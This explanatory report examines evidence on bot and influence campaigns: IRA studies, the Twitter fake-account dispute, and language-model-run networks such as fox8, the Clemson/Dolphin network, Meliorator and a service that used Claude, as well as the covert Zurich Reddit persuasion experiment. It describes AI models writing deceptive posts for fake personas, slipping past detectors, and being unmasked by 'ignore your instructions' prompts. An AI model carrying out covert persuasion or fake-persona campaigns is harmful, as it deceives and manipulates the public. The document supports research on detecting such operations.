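Surveys like these compare people who had many of the agency's posts in their feeds with people who had few or none. If a newspaper quoted a fake American and influenced all its readers, both groups would change by the same amount and the comparison would miss the effect. This could have happened, because Robert Mueller's official investigation found that American news outlets had quoted the agency's tweets as the opinions of real people. One of its accounts, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, had more than 150,000 followers, and senior members of the Trump campaign shared its posts. Eady and colleagues could count such retweets, but not news articles or copies on Facebook. Tucker told Hendrix that a single news story would have to be weighed against everything else people saw during a long campaign. That is a reason to expect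 a small effect from news coverage, but nobody has measured it.

The agency also helped bring protesters and counter-protesters onto a street in Houston in May 2016. They might not have come otherwise, and a national sample of 1,500 would be unlikely to include any of them.

The Twitter study also left out other platforms. Jack Holmes, a writer at Esquire, compared it to "studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) used browsing records from 2017 to follow people who had seen the agency's advertisements. These people did not read noticeably more news afterwards or visit more extreme news sites, but the records could not show their opinions or what they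 did offline. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018) found that the agency's tweets had little influence on whether people posted the same links elsewhere, including on Reddit, except for links to articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. People who believed that a foreign troll farm had decided the 2016 election may have found it easier to believe that the 2020 election was stolen. Tucker called this speculation, and the survey ended too early to test it. He also objected to commentators who cited the study as proof that Russia had not interfered at all, since the study starts from the fact that it did.

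### Experiments in which researchers ran the accounts

A randomised experiment with real propaganda would give stronger evidence, but it would be unethical during an election. Researchers have instead run their own accounts with more benign messages, which changed what some people said or did.

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) tried to reduce racist abuse. The 242 subjects were white men who had tweeted a racist slur at somebody and regularly used offensive language. Munger randomly assigned some of them to receive a reply reminding them that harassment hurts real people. The reply came from an account with a white or black cartoon face and either a handful of followers or about 500 that Munger had bought.

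Only the white account with many followers had a clear effect. Compared with men who received no reply, its targets used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week and 0.11 fewer times a day over the first month. After two months there was no measurable difference. Munger estimated that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in total in the month after the reply. Among the 84 subjects who showed their real name or face, replies from a black account with few followers increased use of the slur. In a later experiment, reported in *Don’t @ Me* (2021), Munger replied to people having uncivil political arguments in October 2016 and found that appeals to morality reduced incivility more than other messages did.

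In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) offered randomly chosen Republicans and Democrats $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts with opposing views. Republicans assigned to the liberal bot became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. Democrats assigned to the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

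The paper also reports an effect of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question about the bot's tweets correctly. This estimate essentially attributes the whole difference between the groups to those 53 people, so it is not independent evidence of a stronger effect. Other research complicates the result. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side made people less hostile to their opponents.

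The participants were the same 1,239 people in whom the agency's accounts had no detectable effect that autumn. The survey could therefore detect a modest change of opinion when the researchers delivered 24 messages a day to several hundred people, but it was much less likely to detect one among 44 people who had come across a few troll posts.

In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues studied how hashtags spread. Students at the Technical University of Denmark invented personas for 39 bots, opened the accounts and wrote the first tweets. Software selected accounts to follow, timed the posts and retweeted the other bots. The bots gained about 25,000 followers. In late 2014, they introduced eight previously unused hashtags, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, to users around San Francisco.

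The researchers compared two models to test whether repetition was enough to make people retweet a hashtag, or whether they needed to see it from several accounts. In the simpler model, a user sees each tweet with probability *q* and retweets each tweet seen with probability *ρ*, independently of the others. The probability of a retweet after *N* tweets is then 1 − (1 − *ρq*)^*N*, whether the tweets come from one account or ten. In the second model, only the number of different accounts matters, and the probability rises sharply near a threshold. The second model fitted the data much better.

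Because the hashtags were new, people were very unlikely to use them without the bots, so the bots clearly caused some of the retweets. It is less certain that having several sources mattered, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or five. People who follow back five strangers may also be quicker to retweet strangers. Also, people who retweeted #getyourflushot did not necessarily get a flu shot.

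### Why the results do not carry over to a covert campaign

In the experiments, the researchers made sure that subjects received the messages. Munger wrote to each subject directly within 24 hours of the abusive tweet, and Bail and colleagues paid people to follow a bot and tested whether they had read its posts. In ordinary use, people can avoid such messages. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* found that users tend to block accounts from the other political side. The agency's posts mostly reached people through retweets from accounts they had chosen to follow, and appeared alongside about 140 posts a day from news media and politicians.

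The outcomes differ as well, since using a slur less often for a month or retweeting a cheerful hashtag takes much less than changing one's vote. The University of Zurich's later experiment with AI-written comments on Reddit has the same problem, because success meant that people said in a discussion that a comment had changed their view. In the experiment on opposing views, opinion moved away from the messages, so even a campaign with a large effect may not have the effect its organizers intended.

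Some of these differences favour a real campaign. Munger sent a single message and Mønsted and colleagues promoted their hashtags for less than three weeks, while the agency had years to build followers, drop what failed and concentrate on the accounts that worked. It could also tell lies that no ethics board would approve. The experiments therefore do not establish an upper limit on what such a campaign could achieve.

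## How many accounts are fake: the Twitter sale of 2022 and later commercial counts

Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency accounts covered a single operation. Nobody has a list of all the fake accounts on a platform, so any total is an estimate. In 2022 one such estimate became a central issue in a lawsuit over the $44 billion sale of Twitter. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company in April, tried to withdraw in July, and claimed that far more than 5% of its users were fake. His side's figures ranged from 5.3% to 33%, largely because they described different groups of accounts.

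### What Twitter counted

In its annual report for 2021, Twitter estimated that "false or spam accounts" made up fewer than 5% of its monetisable daily active users, or mDAU, in the last quarter of the year. An account counted towards mDAU on any day its user logged in through Twitter's website, an app that could show advertisements, or a paid Twitter product. mDAU averaged 217 million that quarter. Someone who used three accounts could count three times.

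The definition leaves out accounts that nobody used that day and accounts that Twitter had already suspended. Twitter said it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, many of them during sign-up. The 5% therefore described the spam that remained after these removals, as Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) pointed out. The definition also seems to exclude accounts that post only through outside software, which shows no advertisements. If so, Twitter's figure left out many of the accounts that researchers call social bots.

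According to Twitter's *Correspondence with SEC* (2022), a letter to the US securities regulator, an account was "false or spam" if it broke at least one of the company's rules on spam and platform manipulation. The term did not mean automated. A person who pasted the same sales pitch under hundreds of strangers' posts could count as spam without using any software, while a program that announced earthquakes was allowed.

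Twitter made the estimate by drawing about 100 accounts a day at random from mDAU, or about 9,000 a quarter. Several trained reviewers judged each account independently. They could see the public profile and private data such as contact details and how and when the user had registered. SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter’s Many Fake Accounts* also lists IP addresses, phone numbers and location. With such data, a reviewer can see, for example, that forty profiles with different names and photos share a phone number. Twitter still warned investors that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

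### Whether 9,000 accounts were enough

Musk's lawyers objected that a sample of 100 accounts was less than 0.00005% of daily users. Twitter called this an elementary statistical error, and it was right, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of a large population. *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) presents Musk's complaint and Twitter's answer paragraph by paragraph.

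Suppose the reviewers find 450 false or spam accounts among 9,000, which is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 9,000), or about 0.23 percentage points, so the true share is very likely between roughly 4.5% and 5.5% (two standard errors either way). If 10% of mDAU were spam, the sample should contain about 900 spam accounts, give or take 60, and finding only 450 by chance would be practically impossible. A single day's sample of 100 accounts would be of little use because its margin is about four points either way, but Twitter combined about 90 days of samples. Techdirt allowed for a margin of 1 point, which is about right when the share is near 50% and wider than necessary when it is near 5%.

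The calculation covers only the error that comes from choosing accounts at random. If 10% of the accounts are spam and the reviewers recognise fewer than half of them, they will report less than 5%, and even a sample of nine million would not correct the error. Musk's stronger complaint was that Twitter had not explained how it chose and instructed its reviewers or how often it overruled them.

His lawyers also found that mDAU for the first quarter of 2022 included more than 14 million accounts that Twitter suspended that quarter. Twitter replied that these accounts added less than 1 million to its reported average of 229 million. Both numbers can be right, because the reported figure is an average of daily counts. An account that was active on six of the quarter's 90 days adds only 6/90 to the average, so 14 million such accounts add about 930,000.

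### The estimates from Musk's side

Musk's lawyers got their highest figure by running Botometer on accounts that had publicly tweeted, retweeted or liked something in the first week of July 2022. It classed 33% of these "visible" accounts as false or spam. Visible accounts made up about 30% of mDAU, and Twitter had supplied no data on the rest. The lawyers assumed that the rest were all genuine and multiplied 33% by 30% to get a minimum of 10% of mDAU.

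This is not a minimum, because the data feed also contained many visible accounts that Twitter did not count in mDAU. For example, a platform might have 1,000 accounts in mDAU, 300 of them visible, and another 100 visible accounts outside mDAU. Suppose a perfect detector finds that 132 of the 400 visible accounts, or 33%, are spam. If 85 of those are outside mDAU, only 47 are inside it, and the platform can truthfully report a spam share of 4.7%.

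Botometer had a record of flagging people as bots, and in May it had given Musk's own account a score of 4 out of 5. Musk's lawyers did not state the cut-off they had used. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the program, told the BBC that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything", according to SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims*.

Musk's side had also hired commercial analysts, including the Israeli company Cyabra, which had caught their attention that May by tweeting an estimate, based on public data, that 13.7% of accounts were fake. *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter* (Duffy and Fung, CNN) reported that Cyabra's second analysis, which used the data feed, put the share at 11% of all users with about 80% confidence. A confidence level normally applies to a range, such as 9% to 13%, so it is unclear what 80% confidence in a single number means.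 Cyabra's software looks at an account's contacts, subjects, posting hours and fluency, among many other things. Its chief executive, Dan Brahmy, said it would probably flag his own grandmother, who posts at odd hours, jumps between topics and makes grammatical mistakes.

Another firm working for Musk arrived at 5.3%. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022) reports that in September, Twitter's lawyer told the judge that neither estimate supported Musk's claim that the number was "wildly higher" than 5%. This was fair for the 5.3% estimate but less so for Cyabra's 11%, which is more than double 5%. However, Cyabra could not express its result as a share of mDAU, so its 11% wasn't comparable with the 5% figure.

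The analysis firm CounterAction came closer to Twitter's own measure. In a report dated 18 July, it concluded that spam made up at least 10% of monetisable accounts and perhaps 14.2%, depending on the method. Its founder told the Associated Press that the data Twitter had withheld would probably show an even higher rate, though the data might equally have shown that some of the accounts were not spam. CounterAction had worked with Emilio Ferrara, who co-authored the estimate of 400,000 election bots and was to be Musk's expert witness. Ferrara's analysis and supporting documents, about 350 pages in all, were part of confidential court filings.

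| Estimate | Share | Accounts it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, last quarter of 2021 | Under 5% | mDAU |
| Cyabra, May 2022 | 13.7% | Twitter accounts, from public data |
| Unnamed firm, July 2022 | 5.3% | Twitter's user base |
| Cyabra, July 2022 | 11% | All users, from the data feed |
| Musk's lawyers, using Botometer | 33% | Visible accounts |
| Musk's lawyers, after multiplying | At least 10% | mDAU |
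| CounterAction, July 2022 | 10% to 14.2% | Monetisable accounts |

The best test would have been for independent reviewers to reassess Twitter's own sample using the same private data. The lawsuit over the sale nearly led to such a test. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, the judge (McCormick, 2022) called Musk's wider requests for data "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021 and to show how it had selected them. No court heard the findings of Musk's experts, because two weeks before the trial Musk agreed to go through with the purchase.

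When Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, became a whistleblower that summer, he seemed at first to support Musk. But the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in CJR, noticed that Zatko had accepted Twitter's figure for mDAU. Zatko objected that Twitter did not discuss how many bots and spam accounts there were outside mDAU. That complaint is reasonable, since people can come across those accounts too, but it didn't help Musk, who had to show that there were too many within mDAU.

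Filippo Menczer, one of Botometer's developers, whom Twitter had consulted earlier that year, guessed that the truth lay between the two sides' claims and said that nobody knew exactly. A later trial did not settle the number either. In March 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Musk liable for misleading Twitter's investors with two tweets from May 2022, but not for a scheme to defraud them (Michigan Public, 2026). One tweet said the deal was "temporarily on hold" while Musk looked into the number of fake accounts. Musk's lawyers expected to win on appeal, according to KRDO.

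### Four percentages for one logo

Companies like Cyabra also count fake accounts in much smaller disputes. On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a new logo that left out the old one's figure of a man leaning against a barrel. Critics on X called the change "woke" and demanded a boycott. The share price fell, and a week later the company restored the old logo.

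PeakMetrics, which sells software for monitoring online narratives, analysed a sample of 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and found signs of bot-like activity in 44.5% of them. The share was 49% among posts calling for a boycott. It was 24% over the period to 5 September, when more than two million posts mentioned the company. Because these are shares of posts, a few very active accounts can raise them considerably. PeakMetrics mentions accounts that repeated the boycott message 10 to 20 times each.

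PeakMetrics also found that 70% of boycott posts used identical phrasing, which it considers a clear sign of templated content. If both percentages refer to the same posts, at least three in ten of the identical messages came from accounts that PeakMetrics did not flag. Identical phrasing can also come from people copying slogans. PeakMetrics calls the bots "AI-driven", but repeating a fixed message doesn't require AI, and its summary contains no other evidence that the bots used it.

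According to the same analysis, human-run meme and activist accounts started the backlash and bots then amplified it. Despite its headline, Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reported that about three-quarters of the posts over the longer period came from people.

Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* classed 21% of the profiles in the discussion as fake. It credits them with 4.45 million "potential views", which is not the number of people who saw the posts, and with 3,268 engagements from genuine profiles, fewer than one per thousand potential views. Cyabra presents the 10.5% fall in the share price as "concrete evidence" of financial damage because it coincided with the peak in fake activity. The fall also coincided with the peak in real anger and with heavy news coverage. Some of the flagged posts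 predicted that the share price would crash, but their writers may have been reacting to a fall that had already begun.

Cracker Barrel's own consultants produced a fourth figure, attributing 32% to 37% of the online activity criticising the company to fake accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025). The four figures neither contradict nor confirm one another, because they cover different things: posts on the first day, posts over 18 days, profiles, and critical activity. Neither PeakMetrics' nor Cyabra's summary identifies the flagged accounts or gives an error rate, though readers can look up the two human-run accounts that PeakMetrics names and search for the hashtags that Cyabra lists.

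Both firms benefit if clients worry about bots. Cyabra advises other brands to work with "authenticity detection services", which it sells, and its customers have included the US State Department. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the counts, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

### One in four replies in Georgia

Just before the November 2026 election, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported Cyabra's findings about the race for governor of Georgia. In some periods, including the week of a debate, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classed as inauthentic. This figure is a peak, and it again refers to replies, not accounts. A person may also run an inauthentic account by hand. The station did not report how many replies Cyabra had examined, what score made an account inauthentic, or how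 often the program was wrong.

Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, which country they were in, or why they attacked both candidates. Rajiv Garg of Emory University suggested to the station that some operators want only to create division. Alternatively, the software may have misclassified some angry supporters of each candidate as fake accounts, in which case the flagged accounts would attack both candidates.

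The strongest evidence in the story is that hundreds of accounts joined the same conversations and posted within seconds of one another, which suggests coordination. Firms that look for such patterns may well find networks, such as the Pro7 profiles, that tests of single accounts miss. Two unconnected accounts that each post 20 times a day, at random moments over 16 hours, will post within five seconds of each other about once every two weeks. Ten such matches in one day could not plausibly be due to chance.

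During a televised debate, however, thousands of people react to the same remark at once, and many of their replies appear within seconds of one another without any coordination. To establish coordination, Cyabra would need to show that the suspicious accounts posted at the same moments far more often than other accounts replying to the same debate, and WSB-TV's story includes no such comparison. Even a convincing result would not show whether software or a group of volunteers was behind the posts. Viewers could read the replies under a candidate's posts, but without a list of the flagged accounts they could not tell which replies Cyabra had counted.

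## The first bot networks run with language models, 2023 to 2025

People had to write the posts for the fake profiles that Grimme and colleagues described in 2017, because no program could write them well enough. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was good enough, and within a few months somebody was apparently using it to write for more than a thousand Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites. Researchers, governments and an AI company have since described several other networks that used AI. In the best documented of them, a language model wrote the posts while people chose the causes, and the public took little notice.

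### Refusals posted by mistake

When ChatGPT declined a request in early 2023, its refusal often contained the words "as an AI language model", and a program that sent its output straight to Twitter would post the refusals too. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and late April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing something ChatGPT had written.

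Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets. Somebody had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The sites copied articles from established publications such as Forbes and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

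The researchers could not see Twitter's sign-in records, so their evidence that the accounts belonged together comes from the accounts' behavior. Each account followed 13 others in the group on average, and the number varied little, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary enormously. Many of the accounts posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other sites. Most profiles mentioned cryptocurrency. The accounts divided their activity in similar proportions, on average 26% original tweets, 36% replies, and 38% retweets and quotes.

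Some of the engagement came from within the network. A pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, and some of the bots chatted with each other. The bots also followed outside accounts, mainly ones that discussed cryptocurrency, and liked and replied to their tweets. Only about 3% of the bots' own tweets linked to the three websites.

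Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text revealed that a language model had written them. Of these, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or negative. Another 12% were replies that the model could not do what the operator had asked, such as open a tweet to answer it. ChatGPT would have carried out harmless instructions without adding such a message, so the 81% doesn't mean that most of the bots' output was hateful.

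Yang and Menczer suspect that a fixed set of probabilities determined how often each account tweeted, replied or retweeted, and that ChatGPT generated only the text. If so, fox8 combined the simple automation of earlier bots with much better text generation than Assenmacher and colleagues had found in public code three years before. Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people read the posts, visited the websites or lost money.

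### How the detectors scored them

Botometer, which Yang and Menczer had helped develop, caught almost none of fox8's 1,140 accounts at a cut-off score of 2.5 out of 5. It had been trained on bots that were active before ChatGPT existed. A fox8 account viewed on its own could fool human experts too.

Programs that look for AI-written text were not much more useful. GPTZero gave nearly everything a score close to zero, including the refusals. OpenAI's classifier recognised the refusals but gave the bots' other tweets scores across its whole range. Averaging its scores for each account distinguished bots from people fairly well in a test collection that was half fox8 bots and half human accounts.

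Yang and Menczer then tried the averaging method on 1,986 accounts drawn from ordinary Twitter traffic in May 2023. It labelled 815 of them, or 41%, as bots. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100. This is the base-rate problem again, since such bots were probably rare in ordinary traffic. Newer tools may do better than those of 2023.

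Methods for detecting coordination would have had more evidence to use, because the fox8 accounts shared links and hashtags and replied to one another. But Yang and Menczer warn that these signals may not help detect a network that behaves differently.

### What a search for mistakes misses

Menczer later explained in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* that the team could identify the accounts because the coders behind them had been "a bit sloppy". The search would have missed operators who read the posts before publishing them, whose requests ChatGPT never refused, or who used a model without such refusals. The method therefore finds careless operators and tends to find those who ask for offensive material, so its findings may not hold for others.

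The search probably missed part of fox8 as well. The paper's figures imply that all 1,140 accounts had posted or shared the phrase at least once, so any account that never did is missing from the count. With 1,205 self-revealing tweets among 1,140 accounts, few accounts can have had more than one. If these tweets were spread at random across the network, so few repeats would mean that most accounts had none, and that the whole network had about 10,000 accounts. This estimate is fragile, however, and falls below 5,000 if the researchers missed just 100 self-revealing tweets.

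Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", and they were probably right that other networks existed. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts in their search results were bots, as in the sample of 100, about 1,000 suspected bots did not belong to fox8. But because they searched for operators' mistakes, they could not tell how many operators had made none.

Investigators learned of later networks in other ways, each with its own blind spots:

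- Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, described at least 686 accounts on X that posed as American conservatives. Most of what the two Clemson University researchers could infer about the software again came from text that the model had posted by mistake.
- In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced a search of 968 X accounts that employees of the Russian broadcaster RT and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had used. The software behind them was called Meliorator. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the FBI had received a tip from another US agency.
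- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reported a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Anthropic develops the language model Claude and could see what the operator had asked it to do.
- Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which became public in August 2025, describe a system for running fake accounts.

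Anthropic's approach best addresses the selection problem, because an AI company can notice an operator who never posts a refusal, but only if the operator uses that company's models. The Clemson network began with OpenAI's technology and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Yang and Menczer had predicted that operators would switch to such models and that self-revealing posts would become rarer. Yet Dolphin also exposed the network, because it often signed its posts and added notes saying that it had followed its instructions.

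### Which tasks passed to software

The table compares the four later cases. The GoLaxy column shows what the company's documents describe, which may differ from anything it has done.

| Task | Clemson network | Meliorator | Service reported by Anthropic | GoLaxy's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Unclear; people made some design choices | Software, using types of persona that operators chose | Operator created personas with Claude's help | A bottleneck for the company |
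| Writing | Language model, on operators' instructions | Unclear; much of the known material was existing video | Claude | AI tools |
| Timing | Probably software | Software, following set scenarios | Not reported | Software |
| Choosing targets | Operators chose candidates and issues; software probably found the posts | Operators, by setting scenarios | Claude judged individual posts; clients set the aims | Software |
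| Replying | Model replied to posts but never answered back | Comments; software could answer direct messages but mostly avoided it | Claude wrote comments | Software |
| Changing the plan | Operators | Operators | Operator and clients | Unclear |

The Clemson network is the clearest example of operators giving orders and leaving the wording to a model. It replied to other people's posts, and each reply was on the topic of the original post. Some of the orders appear in the leaked notes. One specified a right-wing perspective. In another note, the model wrote that its tweet about a murder case did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". The network also posted many replies about sport, probably to make its accounts look like they belonged to ordinary fans.

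People had evidently worked on the profiles too, since many banner pictures matched the profile pictures in colour or theme. Linvill and Warren thought a lone enthusiast was highly unlikely to be responsible, given the number of accounts, the design work and the technical skill. That inference has become weaker as AI makes such work easier. In DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), a researcher said a different network could easily be the work of one person.

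Meliorator automated the opening of accounts, which Grimme and colleagues had found tedious. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes the process. For each account, operators chose a type of persona and as many of its details as they liked. The software filled in the rest, such as a location, a biography and political views, and registered the account on X. Operators then assigned the account prepared scenarios, which the developers called "thoughts", for liking, sharing or commenting on posts.

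There were three types of persona. Those with full profiles did most of the posting, while those with nearly empty profiles mostly liked others' posts. The third type drew on data collected from elsewhere, built a following and amplified the others' messages.

It is unclear whether a language model wrote anything for these accounts. The FBI's director called Meliorator "Generative AI-enhanced", and the advisory says the software could choose a message's topic and framing to suit the persona. But the advisory's text names no language model, and the only specific use of AI it describes is making profiles, including their photos. Three of the Justice Department's four example posts were videos of Vladimir Putin, which a bot can share without writing an argument.

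The service that Anthropic reported handed the most decisions to a language model. Claude assessed each post from a persona's point of view and decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it. If a client wanted support for a new harbour, for example, a bot with a keyword rule would paste its slogan under a post mourning a fisherman who drowned near the old one. A language model can identify the post as mourning and have the persona stay silent or only offer condolences.

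Claude's decisions were about single posts, while the clients supplied the political aims and the operator gave each persona its political position. Anthropic described such systems as working "semi-autonomously" and did not say whether anyone reviewed Claude's choices before the accounts acted on them. The case is a step towards the AI-agent campaigns reported in 2026, but Anthropic did not report that Claude had chosen a goal or revised the strategy.

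Language models can also hold a conversation, but two of these networks made little use of that ability. The Clemson accounts never responded when somebody answered them. Meliorator could handle direct messages but generally did not, because they would have required replies in real time. Conversation also carries a risk for the operator. DW reported that users had started to unmask bots by telling them to ignore their instructions and do something else.

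### How people responded

Linvill and Warren published the most complete figures. By mid-September 2024 the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes for more than 130,000 posts, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake.

Views are a better measure for this network, because people who read the original post can see a reply even if nobody follows the account that wrote it. A typical post had several dozen views. At 36 views each, 130,000 posts would total about 4.7 million views, although the same person may account for many of them. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which suggest to passers-by that a candidate has many supporters. That seems a reasonable account of the aim, but they did not test whether the posts changed anybody's impression.

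The network supported Frank LaRose in Ohio's Republican primary for the Senate and Blake Masters in a Republican primary for the House in Arizona, and both lost. Their losses are only weak evidence that the network failed, since they might have done worse without it. Linvill told Axios (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024) that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year, and that anyone discussing politics online was still probably talking to a real person.

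Hardly anything is known about how many people the Meliorator accounts reached. One of the accounts the FBI cited had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo, and the FBI gave no audience figures for the hundreds of others. X suspended many of the accounts before the government acted and the rest afterward.

Anthropic reported that the service "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts, which works out at a few hundred for each bot. But a bot can engage with a stranger just by liking a post, so the figure may reflect the bots' activity more than anyone's response to it. Nothing the bots posted went viral.

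Anthropic says the operator was not trying to go viral and preferred to promote moderate political views over a long period. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses this case as its example in arguing against the Breakout Scale. But a campaign that does not seek a large audience still has to affect the people it reaches to have influence, and Anthropic published no evidence on whether this one did. It did not name the clients in its summary or identify the accounts, so outsiders have to take its description on trust, although a company has little obvious reason to invent a misuse of its own product.

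### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin, studied the documents and concluded that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational". Their archive page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale".

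These claims centre on the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), it would follow political debates, select targets, write suitable posts and distribute them through hundreds of fake accounts from one control panel. That description comes from material GoLaxy apparently prepared to convince senior figures at the academy that the system was worth having, so it is good evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell.

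The documents are much weaker evidence that GoLaxy used GoPro. Reporters who reviewed them for The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) could not tell whether the company had ever used GoPro to generate and spread propaganda automatically. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The activities they describe also fall short of a large network of independent personas. Around the time of Hong Kong's national security law in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, GoLaxy sorted through 180,000 Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 important ones, and it spread messages that played down opposition to the law. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, much as a troll farm would, with no visible effect. Before Taiwan's election of January 2024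 it recommended messages that it or others could spread. It also planned at least 100 virtual personas that would interact with people in ten scripted scenarios.

GoLaxy also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The profiles are evidence that it collected data, but former US officials told The New York Times they had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. The company denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong. It removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. The removal casts doubt on how open the company was about its clients, but it isn't evidence that the product worked.

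Little evidence links GoLaxy to actual accounts. Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, attributed only four accounts to the company with confidence, The Online Citizen reported. It did so partly because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. There may be many more, since these four are only the ones that left enough evidence to attribute. But the documents describe creating convincing accounts as a bottleneck, and *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) adds that the company had trouble creating them on Facebook and was short of money.

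Ohlberg also examined the wider Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, and found that products sold as "smart" still depended heavily on people. One company's Smart Online Commenting System mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. As of April 2026, Ohlberg judged that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing, and that most systems in use assisted human operators.

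## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

The AI-written networks of 2023 to 2025 mostly addressed people who had not asked to hear from them, and investigators did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. A research team linked to the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion by secretly posting AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. That comparison is much weaker than it looks, and the accounts were less autonomous than the word "bots" in the headlines suggested.

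### How the comments were made

When a reply leads the person who started a discussion to reconsider or modify the view, that person awards the commenter a "delta", written Δ. The researchers used deltas as their measure of persuasion. They described their procedure in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A language model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
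2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions. The "generic" version received only the post. The "personalization" version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" version was a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
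3. The assigned version wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament.
5. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The team launched 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 of them had received shadow bans, which hide an account's comments from everyone else. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 comments a day. This was evidently their combined average, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments over about four months.

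The researchers wrote that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and took this as a hint that AI-run botnets could blend into online communities. The shadow bans are evidence against this. They may have been triggered by something other than the text, such as how new the accounts were, but a real botnet operator would have lost those accounts too.

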